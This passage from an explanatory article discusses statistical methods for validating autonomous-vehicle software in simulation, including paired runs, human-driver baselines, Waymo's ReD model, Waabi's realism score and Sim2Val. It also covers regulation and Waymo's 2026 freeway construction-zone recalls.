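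Paired runs stay partly correlated however much their traffic diverges, because they share a route and time of day. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the variance of trip times is 100. Suppose 80 of this comes from the route and time of day, and 20 from the particular cars and pedestrians along the way. The correlation is then at least 0.8, and it rises to 0.9 if the shared seed keeps half of the remaining variation in common. If the trips diverge so early that the seed contributes nothing, the developer needs 4,000 pairs instead of 2,000, still far fewer than 20,000.

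Evidence from public health suggests that pairing works less well when the two versions differ more. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) simulated a programme to prevent deaths from severe bleeding after childbirth. Pairing cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of 38 in one comparison and 3 in another. If the two runs in each pair have equal variance, these reductions imply correlations of about 0.97 and 0.67. The correlation was lower for maternal deaths, which the programme prevents directly, than for births, especially when the programme reached 90% of women. Similarly, paired simulations of two driving releases will stay alike for longer if the releases differ only in how they park than if they differ in how they merge.

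Pairing usually helps less with collisions than with travel time, because a collision requires another road user to be in a particular place at a particular moment, and this may not recur once the two releases' trips diverge. Suppose the old release has 50 collisions and the new one 40 on the same set of trips. If 30 collisions are common to both, the difference depends only on the 20 that only the old release had and the 10 that only the new one had. The standard error of the difference is then √30, or about 5.5 collisions, compared with 9.5 for unpaired trips. If the trips diverge so much that only 2 collisions are common to both, the standard error is 9.3, almost the same as for unpaired trips.

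If one release fails to complete a trip, the pair has no difference in travel time and has to be handled separately. If the new release gets stuck mainly on difficult trips, where it would also have been slow, leaving out those pairs makes it look faster than it is. The developer can report the completion rate next to the travel time, or include in the travel time the wait and ride until another car gets the stranded rider to the destination.

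### Counting trips instead of events

A simulated trip contains many events, and it is tempting to treat each one as a separate piece of evidence. But events within a trip share the same weather, the same density of traffic and the consequences of earlier mistakes. If *m* is the number of events per trip and *r* the correlation between events in the same trip, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent events by a factor of

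1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Suppose a release drives 1,000 trips with 20 junctions each, and the correlation between its hesitations at different junctions on the same trip is 0.1. The factor is 2.9, so the 20,000 crossings provide only as much information as about 6,900 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make the reported interval 1.7 times too narrow.

In an extreme case, a car that keeps returning to the same closed road could request help six times on one trip. Those requests all come from one fault, so they are much weaker evidence of a general problem than six requests on six different trips. A developer can avoid treating them as independent by adding up the events for each trip and calculating the uncertainty from the variation between trips or, in a paired comparison, between pairs.

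Trips can also depend on each other. If 100 simulated trips are variations on the same logged start, they mostly show how the software handles that start. Similarly, Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment* that creating variations on recorded crashes increases the number of cases but does not make them more representative.

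### Simulated software and real human drivers

Tan and colleagues suggest using whole-trip simulation to compare the software's travel time with that of average human drivers. If the human times come from real roads, only the software's time contains simulation error, so the comparison includes the whole sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulated and the real value.

For example, if simulated lights change at random moments, as those in SceneDiffuser++ might, a car could wait an average of 22.5 seconds too long at each 45-second red light. Six such lights would add 2 minutes and 15 seconds to a trip. Two releases that met the same number of red lights would both lose this time, so the comparison between them would not change. But on a 20-minute trip, software that was as fast as people would appear 11% slower than recorded human drivers.

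The trips being compared also have to match. In the example below, the simulated software takes a minute longer than human drivers both at rush hour and at other times, yet its overall average is 1.4 minutes shorter because fewer of its trips are at rush hour.

| | Share of human trips | Human average | Share of simulated trips | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | 40% | 30 min | 20% | 31 min |
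| Other times | 60% | 18 min | 80% | 19 min |
| All trips | 100% | 22.8 min | 100% | 21.4 min |

An analyst can correct this by comparing trips at the same hour, or by giving each hour the same weight on both sides of the comparison. The same applies to weather, but simulated drivers must also slow down in rain as much as real drivers do.

How to match routes depends on the purpose of the comparison. A passenger cares about the time between two addresses, so the software should be free to choose its own route. To find out whether the software drives too hesitantly, an analyst should compare it with people on the same streets. People who exceed the speed limit complicate both comparisons. On a 10-kilometre drive with a limit of 50 km/h, software travelling steadily at the limit takes 12 minutes, while a person travelling steadily at 55 km/h takes just under 11, so the software is slower only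 because it obeys the limit.

Human trips to compare with are also hard to find. A test vehicle's sensors record other drivers only while they are nearby, so data on whole trips would have to come from another source, such as phones or taxis.

#### Adjusting human crash rates

The same problems arise when developers compare a simulated crash rate with human crash records, and under-reporting adds another. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 24.3% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, in addition to the roughly 60% of damage-only crashes that do. Suppose police records show 2 crashes per million miles, 0.6 with injuries and 1.4 without. Dividing each rate by the share of those crashes that people report gives 0.8 and 3.5, or about 4.3 in total. A simulated rate of 3 crashes per million miles would be 50% higher than the unadjusted human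 rate but 30% lower than the adjusted one. Even the adjusted rate leaves out contacts without any damage, which a simulator may count.

Favaro and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a "credibility paradox". A developer knows about nearly all of its own minor collisions, but records of human drivers' minor collisions are poor. Records of human drivers' serious crashes are much better, but a developer's fleet has too few serious crashes to give a precise rate. Waymo supplements the human data with dashcam footage from private companies and studies that record ordinary driving. It also compares each severity and type of conflict separately, so that good evidence about one kind of collision does not hide weak evidence about another.

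Human crash rates also have to come from similar driving. Waymo (2026) compares its cars' record on real roads with that of human drivers in the same areas over the same period. In more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than the human drivers did over the same distance. Simulation error doesn't affect this comparison, but the miles come from software already in service, not a release candidate.

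A developer can estimate a candidate release's crash rate by combining the current release's road record with a paired simulation of both releases. Suppose the current release has 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles on the road, and a simulator that produces only 70% of real crashes gives 0.21 for the current release and 0.19 for the candidate. The candidate has about 10% fewer crashes in simulation, and applying this reduction to the road record gives 0.27, which the developer can compare with the human rate. Comparing 0.19 with the human rate instead would make the candidate look much safer than it is. The estimate of 0.27 is correct if the simulator misses the same share of both releases' crashes, which is easier to achieve than a correct crash rate.

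### A simulated human in the same traffic

Developers can also replace the software in the simulator with a model of a human driver. Wimmer and colleagues recommend a similar approach for testing safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. They belong to P.E.A.R.S., a group of 31 organisations trying to standardise such tests. A study needs a baseline, a set of cases without the new system. Even when the baseline comes from recorded crashes with known outcomes, Wimmer and colleagues advise simulating those crashes without the system. The same tool then produces both sets of results, so the difference comes from the new system rather than the method.

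They distinguish several ways to build a baseline:

| Baseline | Source of the cases | Suitability for long simulations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recorded cases, unchanged | Limited to the recording, at most 5 seconds in one German crash database |
| B | Recorded cases with changes or additions | Can extend a case by a couple of seconds |
| C1 | A few typical cases built from statistics | Free choice of length |
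| C2 | Many cases sampled from statistics or generated by driver models | Free choice of length |

Trip-level simulation belongs in C2. This baseline can include traffic that reacts to the vehicle over a long period, but its cases no longer correspond directly to real ones. The result therefore depends heavily on the model of human driving and on whether the model's crashes happen for the same reasons as real ones. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, found that artificial crashes generated from recordings of ordinary driving can be less severe than real crashes and give inaccurate estimates of a safety system's benefit.

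C2 allows the baseline and the new system to face different cases, and studies that use it can be very large. To detect a 10% effect on collisions between right-turning cars and cyclists, one study cited by Wimmer and colleagues simulated 200 million cyclist crossings for the baseline and 200 million for each of three versions of the system.

Developers must also decide which human to simulate. An average driver is sometimes distracted, tired or drunk, so software could outperform this driver and still hit people whom an attentive driver would have avoided. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, instead uses a skilled and attentive driver to decide which collisions are preventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* proposes simulating this driver many times in each scenario, which gives a probability of collision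 rather than a yes or no.

The usefulness of such a standard depends on how accurately it simulates a human driver. Olleja compared the regulation's models with real drivers in dangerous situations and found that the models did not perform like the competent and careful drivers they are meant to represent.

### How ReD avoids a collision

Waymo's reference driver, ReD, is a more detailed attempt to simulate a careful and competent human. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about what they expect and prefer to observe. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works. The simulated driver repeats these steps many times during a conflict:

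1. **Perception.** The driver judges another car's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast the image grows. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, approaching at speed *v*, the image grows at a rate of about *wv*/*d*². At three times the distance, it grows nine times more slowly. The driver does not notice growth below a certain threshold.
2. **Prediction.** The driver imagines many paths the other car could take. Paths that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane, count as more likely until the other car starts to break those norms.
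3. **Surprise.** The driver checks how bad the current plan now looks and adds up this "surprise" over time. The plan stays in place until the total reaches a threshold.
4. **A new plan.** The driver then considers a limited number of alternatives. The best one avoids a collision or makes it less severe, while keeping a safe distance, staying in lane, maintaining speed and avoiding harsh braking or steering as far as possible.

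In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front car brakes hard. The driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change plans, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. This response time is not set in advance, and the same steps produce a different one at other speeds or distances.

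#### Tests against human drivers

Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested the model on a third kind without further changes.

| Conflict | Human data | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Earlier studies of response times and braking | 896 |
| An oncoming car enters the driver's lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three versions, in a driving simulator | 64 per version |
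| A car turns right on red without yielding (not used for tuning) | 26 people for each of two versions, in a driving simulator | 96 per version |

When the car ahead braked, the model took longer to respond if the initial gap was larger, much as people do. It also braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do.

The oncoming car was most dangerous when it headed straight at the driver, because there was no clear escape on either side. Most people collided in this version, and the model collided in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, it collided in 52%, so the limit on how many plans it considers accounts for part of its human-like collision rate. When the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, however, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

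In the right-turn conflict, the model, like human drivers, mostly avoided a collision if the other car had first stopped and often collided if it had not. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers' times. These results are the strongest evidence for the model because the researchers had not adjusted it to these data.

They also removed individual mechanisms to see which mattered. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model responded much faster and avoided every collision with the car that had not stopped. Using that version as a benchmark would set a higher standard than people can meet.

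ReD behaves much like typical participants in these experiments, including when they fail. Waymo's description of it as a "careful, competent" driver is a somewhat different claim. In the worst version of the oncoming-car conflict, software that collided 70% of the time would still do better than ReD. This shows how hard the conflict is for people, but a regulator might reasonably expect more from a machine.

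### Conflicts and whole trips

ReD is currently suited to simulating conflicts, not whole trips. Every test that Schumann and colleagues compared with human data involved one conflict with a single other vehicle. Waymo writes that ReD can also model how a driver anticipates risks and avoids a conflict, which is plausible because ReD extends an earlier model of routine driving.

On a whole trip, a driver has to deal with many road users who respond to each other, but ReD assumes that other vehicles do not respond to what it does. A real driver who edges forward at a busy junction to be let in depends on the other driver responding. Waymo says ReD is fully automated and does not rely on hand-coded rules, but in the published experiments the researchers chose the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction and planning methods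 may not extend easily to more complex roads and interactions.

A learned traffic model can drive for minutes, but it may respond unrealistically in an emergency. When Schumann and colleagues tried one called ADAPT in the oncoming-car conflict, it did not match human behaviour well. They suggest that conflicts are too rare in such models' training data.

A developer could combine the two, using a learned model for ordinary driving and ReD for conflicts. The learned model would largely determine how often conflicts arise, and ReD would determine how many of them end in a collision. Errors in the learned model would still affect the outcome. If the learned model followed other cars too closely, for example, ReD would take over with too little room to brake and would crash more often than a careful driver.

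This combination would still not represent an average driver, because ReD is never distracted. In the right-turn experiment, when the car did not stop, about a tenth of the people facing it crashed without any noticeable reaction. A simulated average driver would need such lapses at realistic moments. Olleja found that drivers following another car look away from the road less often and more briefly as a collision gets closer, but adjust only modestly to the risk of a short following distance. Adding distraction at random moments would therefore put too much of it into urgent situations.

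Emergencies matter much less for travel time, so a learned model of ordinary driving could be enough if it can follow a set route. The simulated human and the software could drive the same trips with the same seeds, so unrealistic traffic lights would delay both. The developer would first have to check that the simulated human drives at realistic speeds and accepts realistic gaps in traffic.

The simulated human should not be a copy of the model that controls the traffic. Traffic models cope better with copies of themselves, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the simulated human could appear safer than the software even if the two drove equally well on the road.

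## Checking simulated results against the road

Every comparison between software releases, or between software and human drivers, depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving. Developers can check the simulator against a single drive by repeating that drive in simulation with the same software. For a whole fleet, they can use the simulator to predict how often an event will happen, then count how often it happens on the road.

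### Waabi's paired runs

Waabi, a company that develops driverless trucks, has published a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), a post on the company's website, explains how engineers calculate it. They start with a recording of a real drive and build a digital twin, a virtual copy of the scene that includes the other road users, the weather, the light and details such as traffic cones. They then put a simulated truck in the same situation as the real one at a chosen moment. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* compares this to copying a freeze-frame into the simulator and pressing play.

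From that moment, the driving software controls the simulated truck, and the other road users react to it. The run continues for a fixed time, typically tens of seconds. Engineers then compare the simulated truck's path with the path the real truck took under the same software release:

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi describes the 99.7% as an average. Urtasun also gives scores for five runs, which range from 99.0% to 99.8%. In all five, the truck changes lanes or makes room for other vehicles, and none involves an emergency.

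Urtasun does not say how many runs the average covers or what the distance is divided by. If the divisor is the distance travelled, a score of 99.7% allows a fairly large error. A truck at 65 mph covers 580 metres in 20 seconds, and 0.3% of that is 1.7 metres. An error of 1.7 metres along the road amounts to 0.06 seconds of driving, which rarely matters. The same error sideways would put a 2.6-metre-wide truck in a 3.7-metre lane more than a metre over the line.

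A high score is still informative, because many parts of the simulator have to work together to produce it. Urtasun mentions the sensor data, the behaviour of other road users, the truck's gear shifts and the software's response time. If the simulated software responded a tenth of a second too quickly, for instance, the truck would start braking 2.9 metres too early.

Paired runs also catch errors that overall statistics miss. A truck could brake hard the same number of times in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. In Urtasun's example, the simulated truck brakes because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and the real truck brakes because it falsely detects pieces of tyre on a highway. The histograms of braking would match, but an engineer using the simulator to find the fault would look in the wrong place.

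### From matching paths to crash rates

The result is good evidence that the simulator replicates drives like those Waabi repeated, but it does not establish that the simulator would produce the right crash rate. Urtasun goes further, calling the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully replicates real driving.

An average score can hide rare failures. If a simulator reproduced 990 of 1,000 drives perfectly and scored 70% on the other ten, its average would be 99.7%. In those ten drives, the real truck might have braked hard for debris that the simulated truck never detected. Crashes are more likely in drives like these than in the 990 that matched.

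Even 1,000 simulated runs that perfectly matched the road would be weak evidence about crashes. At 65 mph, 1,000 runs of 20 seconds cover about 360 miles. If there were no serious mismatches in that distance, engineers could be 95% confident only that serious mismatches occur less than once every 120 miles. Urtasun estimates that human drivers have roughly one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles, and covering that distance would take about 28 million 20-second runs.

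Paired runs also do not test exposure, or how often the simulator generates a situation on its own, because they start from situations that a real truck encountered. A simulator could reproduce every recorded cut-in accurately and still generate half as many cut-ins per mile as occur on the real highway.

Comparing a simulated path with the real one stops working on longer drives, even if the simulator is perfect, because a 45-second wait at a red light in only one run can put two runs of the same route 375 metres apart at 30 km/h. To check trip statistics, developers have to compare many pairs of real and simulated trips, and they can use those pairs to correct the simulated average.

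### Correcting simulated averages with real drives

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, combines a small set of real drives with a large set of simulated ones. It uses control variates, a statistical method that improves an estimate of one quantity with measurements of a related one that are easier to collect.

A developer might drive 100 trips on the road that average 21 minutes. Simulated versions of the same trips average 20 minutes, and another 10,000 simulated trips average 20.6. Judging by the simulations, the 100 trips happened to be 0.6 minutes shorter than usual, so the developer can add 0.6 to the road average and estimate 21.6 minutes. The simulated trips are a minute too short, but this error affects both simulated averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

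More generally, let *F* be the result of a real drive and *G* the result of its simulated twin. With *n* pairs and *k* additional simulated drives, the estimate is

average of *F* + *β* × (average of *G* in the additional drives − average of *G* in the pairs)

The factor *β* sets how much of the simulated difference to apply, and the example used a value of 1. Its best value is *k*/(*n* + *k*) × Cov(*F*, *G*)/Var(*G*), so the estimate relies less on a simulator whose results are poorly related to those on the road. If *ρ* is the correlation between real drives and their twins, the variance of the estimate is then

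(Var(*F*)/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*n* + *k*))

When simulated drives far outnumber real ones, *k*/(*n* + *k*) is close to 1, and the variance falls to about 1 − *ρ*² times its value without simulation. The number of real drives needed for a given precision falls by the same factor.

| Correlation between real drives and their twins | Real drives needed, instead of 1,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 | 1% |
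| 0.5 | 750 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 360 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 190 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 98% |

If the drives are of similar length, the saving in miles is the same. If there are only as many additional simulated drives as real ones, a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the variance by 32% instead of 64%.

#### Results on the road and in simulation

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving at intersections and on curving roads. Their simulator reconstructs logged scenes and can draw new camera views when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections and 75 on curving roads, with another 781 simulated drives at intersections and 423 on curving roads. They estimated how close the ego vehicle came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

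The correlations were above 0.9, and the variance fell by 70% to 83%. The largest possible reduction with this many simulated drives was about 85%. For the closest distance at intersections, the 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have given.

This is a strong result for reconstructed scenes, but a generated trip would probably have a lower correlation. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on where the surrounding traffic was, and the simulator copied that traffic from the log. A simulated city doesn't reproduce the particular cars that a real vehicle met on its trip.

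A developer could instead pair trips that share a start, a destination and a time of day. If these factors account for 80% of the variance in trip times, and the simulator reproduces their effect but not the particular traffic on each trip, the correlation is 0.8. Averaging many simulations of each trip would remove the chance variation in the simulated traffic, raising the correlation to about 0.89 and the saving from 64% to 80%. Luo and colleagues suggest repeated simulations as future work.

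Another experiment used the same method to predict closed-loop results in nuPlan from open-loop tests, which take less computation. In scenes near long vehicles, 350 closed-loop runs combined with open-loop data gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone. Adding a small neural network that predicted each closed-loop result from the open-loop scores and scene features reduced the number of runs needed to 303. Both kinds of test are simulations, so the experiment doesn't show whether simulated results match those on the road.

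In a third experiment, simulation poorly predicted how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between real and simulated errors over 200 pairs, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, partly because 40 to 50 of the real runs were used to train the model.

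#### Correction and rare crashes

A low correlation is a bigger obstacle for crashes than for trip times. If crashes are rare, and equally common on the road and in simulation, the correlation is approximately the share of real crashes that also occur in the simulated twin. A simulator that reproduced 80% of them would reduce the real miles needed by 64%, one that reproduced half would reduce them by 25%, and one that reproduced a tenth would reduce them by 1%. Reproducing a crash is difficult because a small difference in timing can decide whether two vehicles touch. At 15 metres per second, a car running 0.2 seconds late is 3 metres further back.

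Most small sets of real drives also contain no crashes. At one crash per million miles, 100,000 miles of paired driving would have a 90% chance of containing none. Every value of *F* would be zero, and so would the measured correlation. The method would give the simulated results no weight and estimate a crash rate of zero, and its variance formula would give an interval of zero width. The developer could conclude only that the rate was probably below 30 crashes per million miles.

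As with Waymo's predicted collision rate, near collisions can help only if the developer knows how often they lead to crashes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average can miss safety-critical failures, and call for methods that address the worst outcomes.

The real drives must also be typical of the driving the developer wants to predict. For example, simulated trips might be one minute too short on ordinary streets and three minutes too short on difficult ones. If all the real drives took place on difficult streets, the correction would add three minutes to every trip. In a city with mostly ordinary streets, the corrected estimate would then be about two minutes too long.

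A new release needs real drives of its own, because the method cannot estimate the release's average from another version alone. However, Luo and colleagues point out that logs from an earlier version can replace the simulated results, as long as the two versions' results are well correlated on the same kinds of drive.

### What regulators require

Regulators also have to decide when to accept simulated results as evidence. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is Regulation 185 and covers cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence,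 that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk.

S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the UN framework requires credible test methods, such as simulation, track tests and real-road driving. The forum also prepared a Global Technical Regulation on the same subject. In March, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described the draft as based on safety management and audits rather than explicit performance metrics. Under such an approach, a realism score of 99.7% would be one piece of evidence in the manufacturer's argument rather than a pass mark.

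GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* summarises guidance that includes frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility and covers how a vehicle performs in ordinary, critical and failure situations. These categories apply to tests of any length, and a single trip could include all three. The European Union's earlier Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also requires manufacturers to show that the simulations they rely on are credible.

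The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what it wants to prove. Paired runs of 20 seconds could support a claim about how the software responds to cut-ins, but not one about how many trips end with a stranded car. The simulator might put too few obstacles on the route or give the car too little time to get stuck, so the manufacturer would have to compare whole simulated trips with whole real ones.

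### Testing a prediction on a fleet

A large fleet can quickly provide enough rides to check a simulator's predictions of common outcomes, such as average trip time. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. If trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the average over 500,000 independent rides has a standard error of less than a second. A week of rides would therefore be enough to detect an error of even 10 seconds in the simulator's average trip time.

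Predicted crash rates take much longer to check. If rides average 5 miles, the fleet drives 10 million miles in four weeks. A release with a predicted rate of 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles should have about three such crashes in that distance. If it has eight or more, the prediction is probably too low, because this would happen only about 1% of the time if the prediction were right. But if the true rate were twice the predicted one, the fleet would still have fewer than eight crashes about 74% of the time. A gradual rollout limits the harm from a wrong prediction, but it also provides fewer miles for detecting the error.

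Waymo's published safety record compares its cars with human drivers, not with its own predictions. According to Nusca, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than people in the places where the cars have driven. Outsiders would need the predicted rates for the same releases, roads and period to check whether simulation predicted this.

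A simulator could predict the crash rate correctly and still leave out a dangerous situation that has not yet caused any crashes. Developers therefore also need to compare how often each kind of situation and error occurs in simulation and on the road.

### Waymo's freeway incidents

Freeway construction repeatedly caused problems for Waymo in 2026, but it didn't cause injuries that would have affected the company's crash record. Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before California passengers could start taking freeway trips in November 2025, according to Nusca.

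NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

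Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Nusca reports that passenger rides there resumed gradually from late July.

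The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo says none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury.

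In another incident that week, a Waymo car briefly drove onto a freeway shoulder to get around police who were holding back traffic, but the police blocked it.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The spokesperson said the incident with the police also contributed to the decision.

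Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. On 19 November, it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo's only remedy by the end of the month was to keep the cars off freeways temporarily. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the recall.

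#### Exposure to closed lanes

Waymo's remedies addressed different parts of the risk. The June software was meant to lower the chance that a car that met a closed lane would enter it. Waymo described the 6 November update as a way to reduce exposure to closed lanes. Keeping cars off freeways eliminates that exposure, much as Cruise eliminated exposure to unprotected left turns by disabling them.

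The counts alone do not show whether the June remedy worked. Waymo reported 13 incidents in April and May and 11 from 1 October to 9 November, but its cars could have passed very different numbers of closures in the two periods. If they passed 1,000 closures in the spring and 5,000 in the autumn, the chance of entering one fell from 1.3% to 0.22%. If they passed 1,000 in both periods, it fell only to 1.1%.

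The incidents were not all independent. The three cars on 9 November entered the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, so a single fault in how the software interprets one arrangement of cones may explain all three. Each car was still a separate danger to the workers inside the closure.

#### Simulating a closed freeway

NHTSA's recall report does not describe what Waymo tested before it released the original software or the June remedy. Waymo's simulations may have left out such closures, or included only ones that the simulated cars handled correctly. Waymo may also have seen the fault in simulation and underestimated how often it would occur. We therefore can't conclude from the incidents that Waymo's simulator made a wrong prediction, but they do show what kinds of situations a trip simulator must be able to generate.

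A freeway closure can affect a trip well before the car reaches the cones. The route planner may have data on a planned closure, and signs on the ramp may direct drivers to another route. If the car enters anyway, it has to detect the mistake, slow down for workers and find a safe exit, perhaps with remote help. At 65 mph, a car takes almost two minutes to drive through a two-mile closure, while a ten-second test covers only 290 metres of it.

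Police can also spend several minutes holding back traffic by crossing the lanes in front of it. Software that waits 30 seconds and then tries to overtake would pass a ten-second test. A trip simulator could reveal the fault, but only if its police cars kept crossing the lanes for long enough and the other traffic stayed behind them.

Models that learn from short recordings of ordinary traffic are poorly suited to simulating lane closures. SceneDiffuser++, for example, generates road users and traffic lights, so engineers would have to add the signs, cones and closed lanes. They would also have to make the simulated traffic obey the closure, because the ego vehicle could follow a simulated car that drove through the cones.

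According to Nusca, California will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It could also stage closures on a test track and repeat them in simulation to check that the software makes the same choices in both. Engineers could then vary the cones, signs and lighting in simulation. They would still need records of real closures to know how often a car would encounter each kind of closure.
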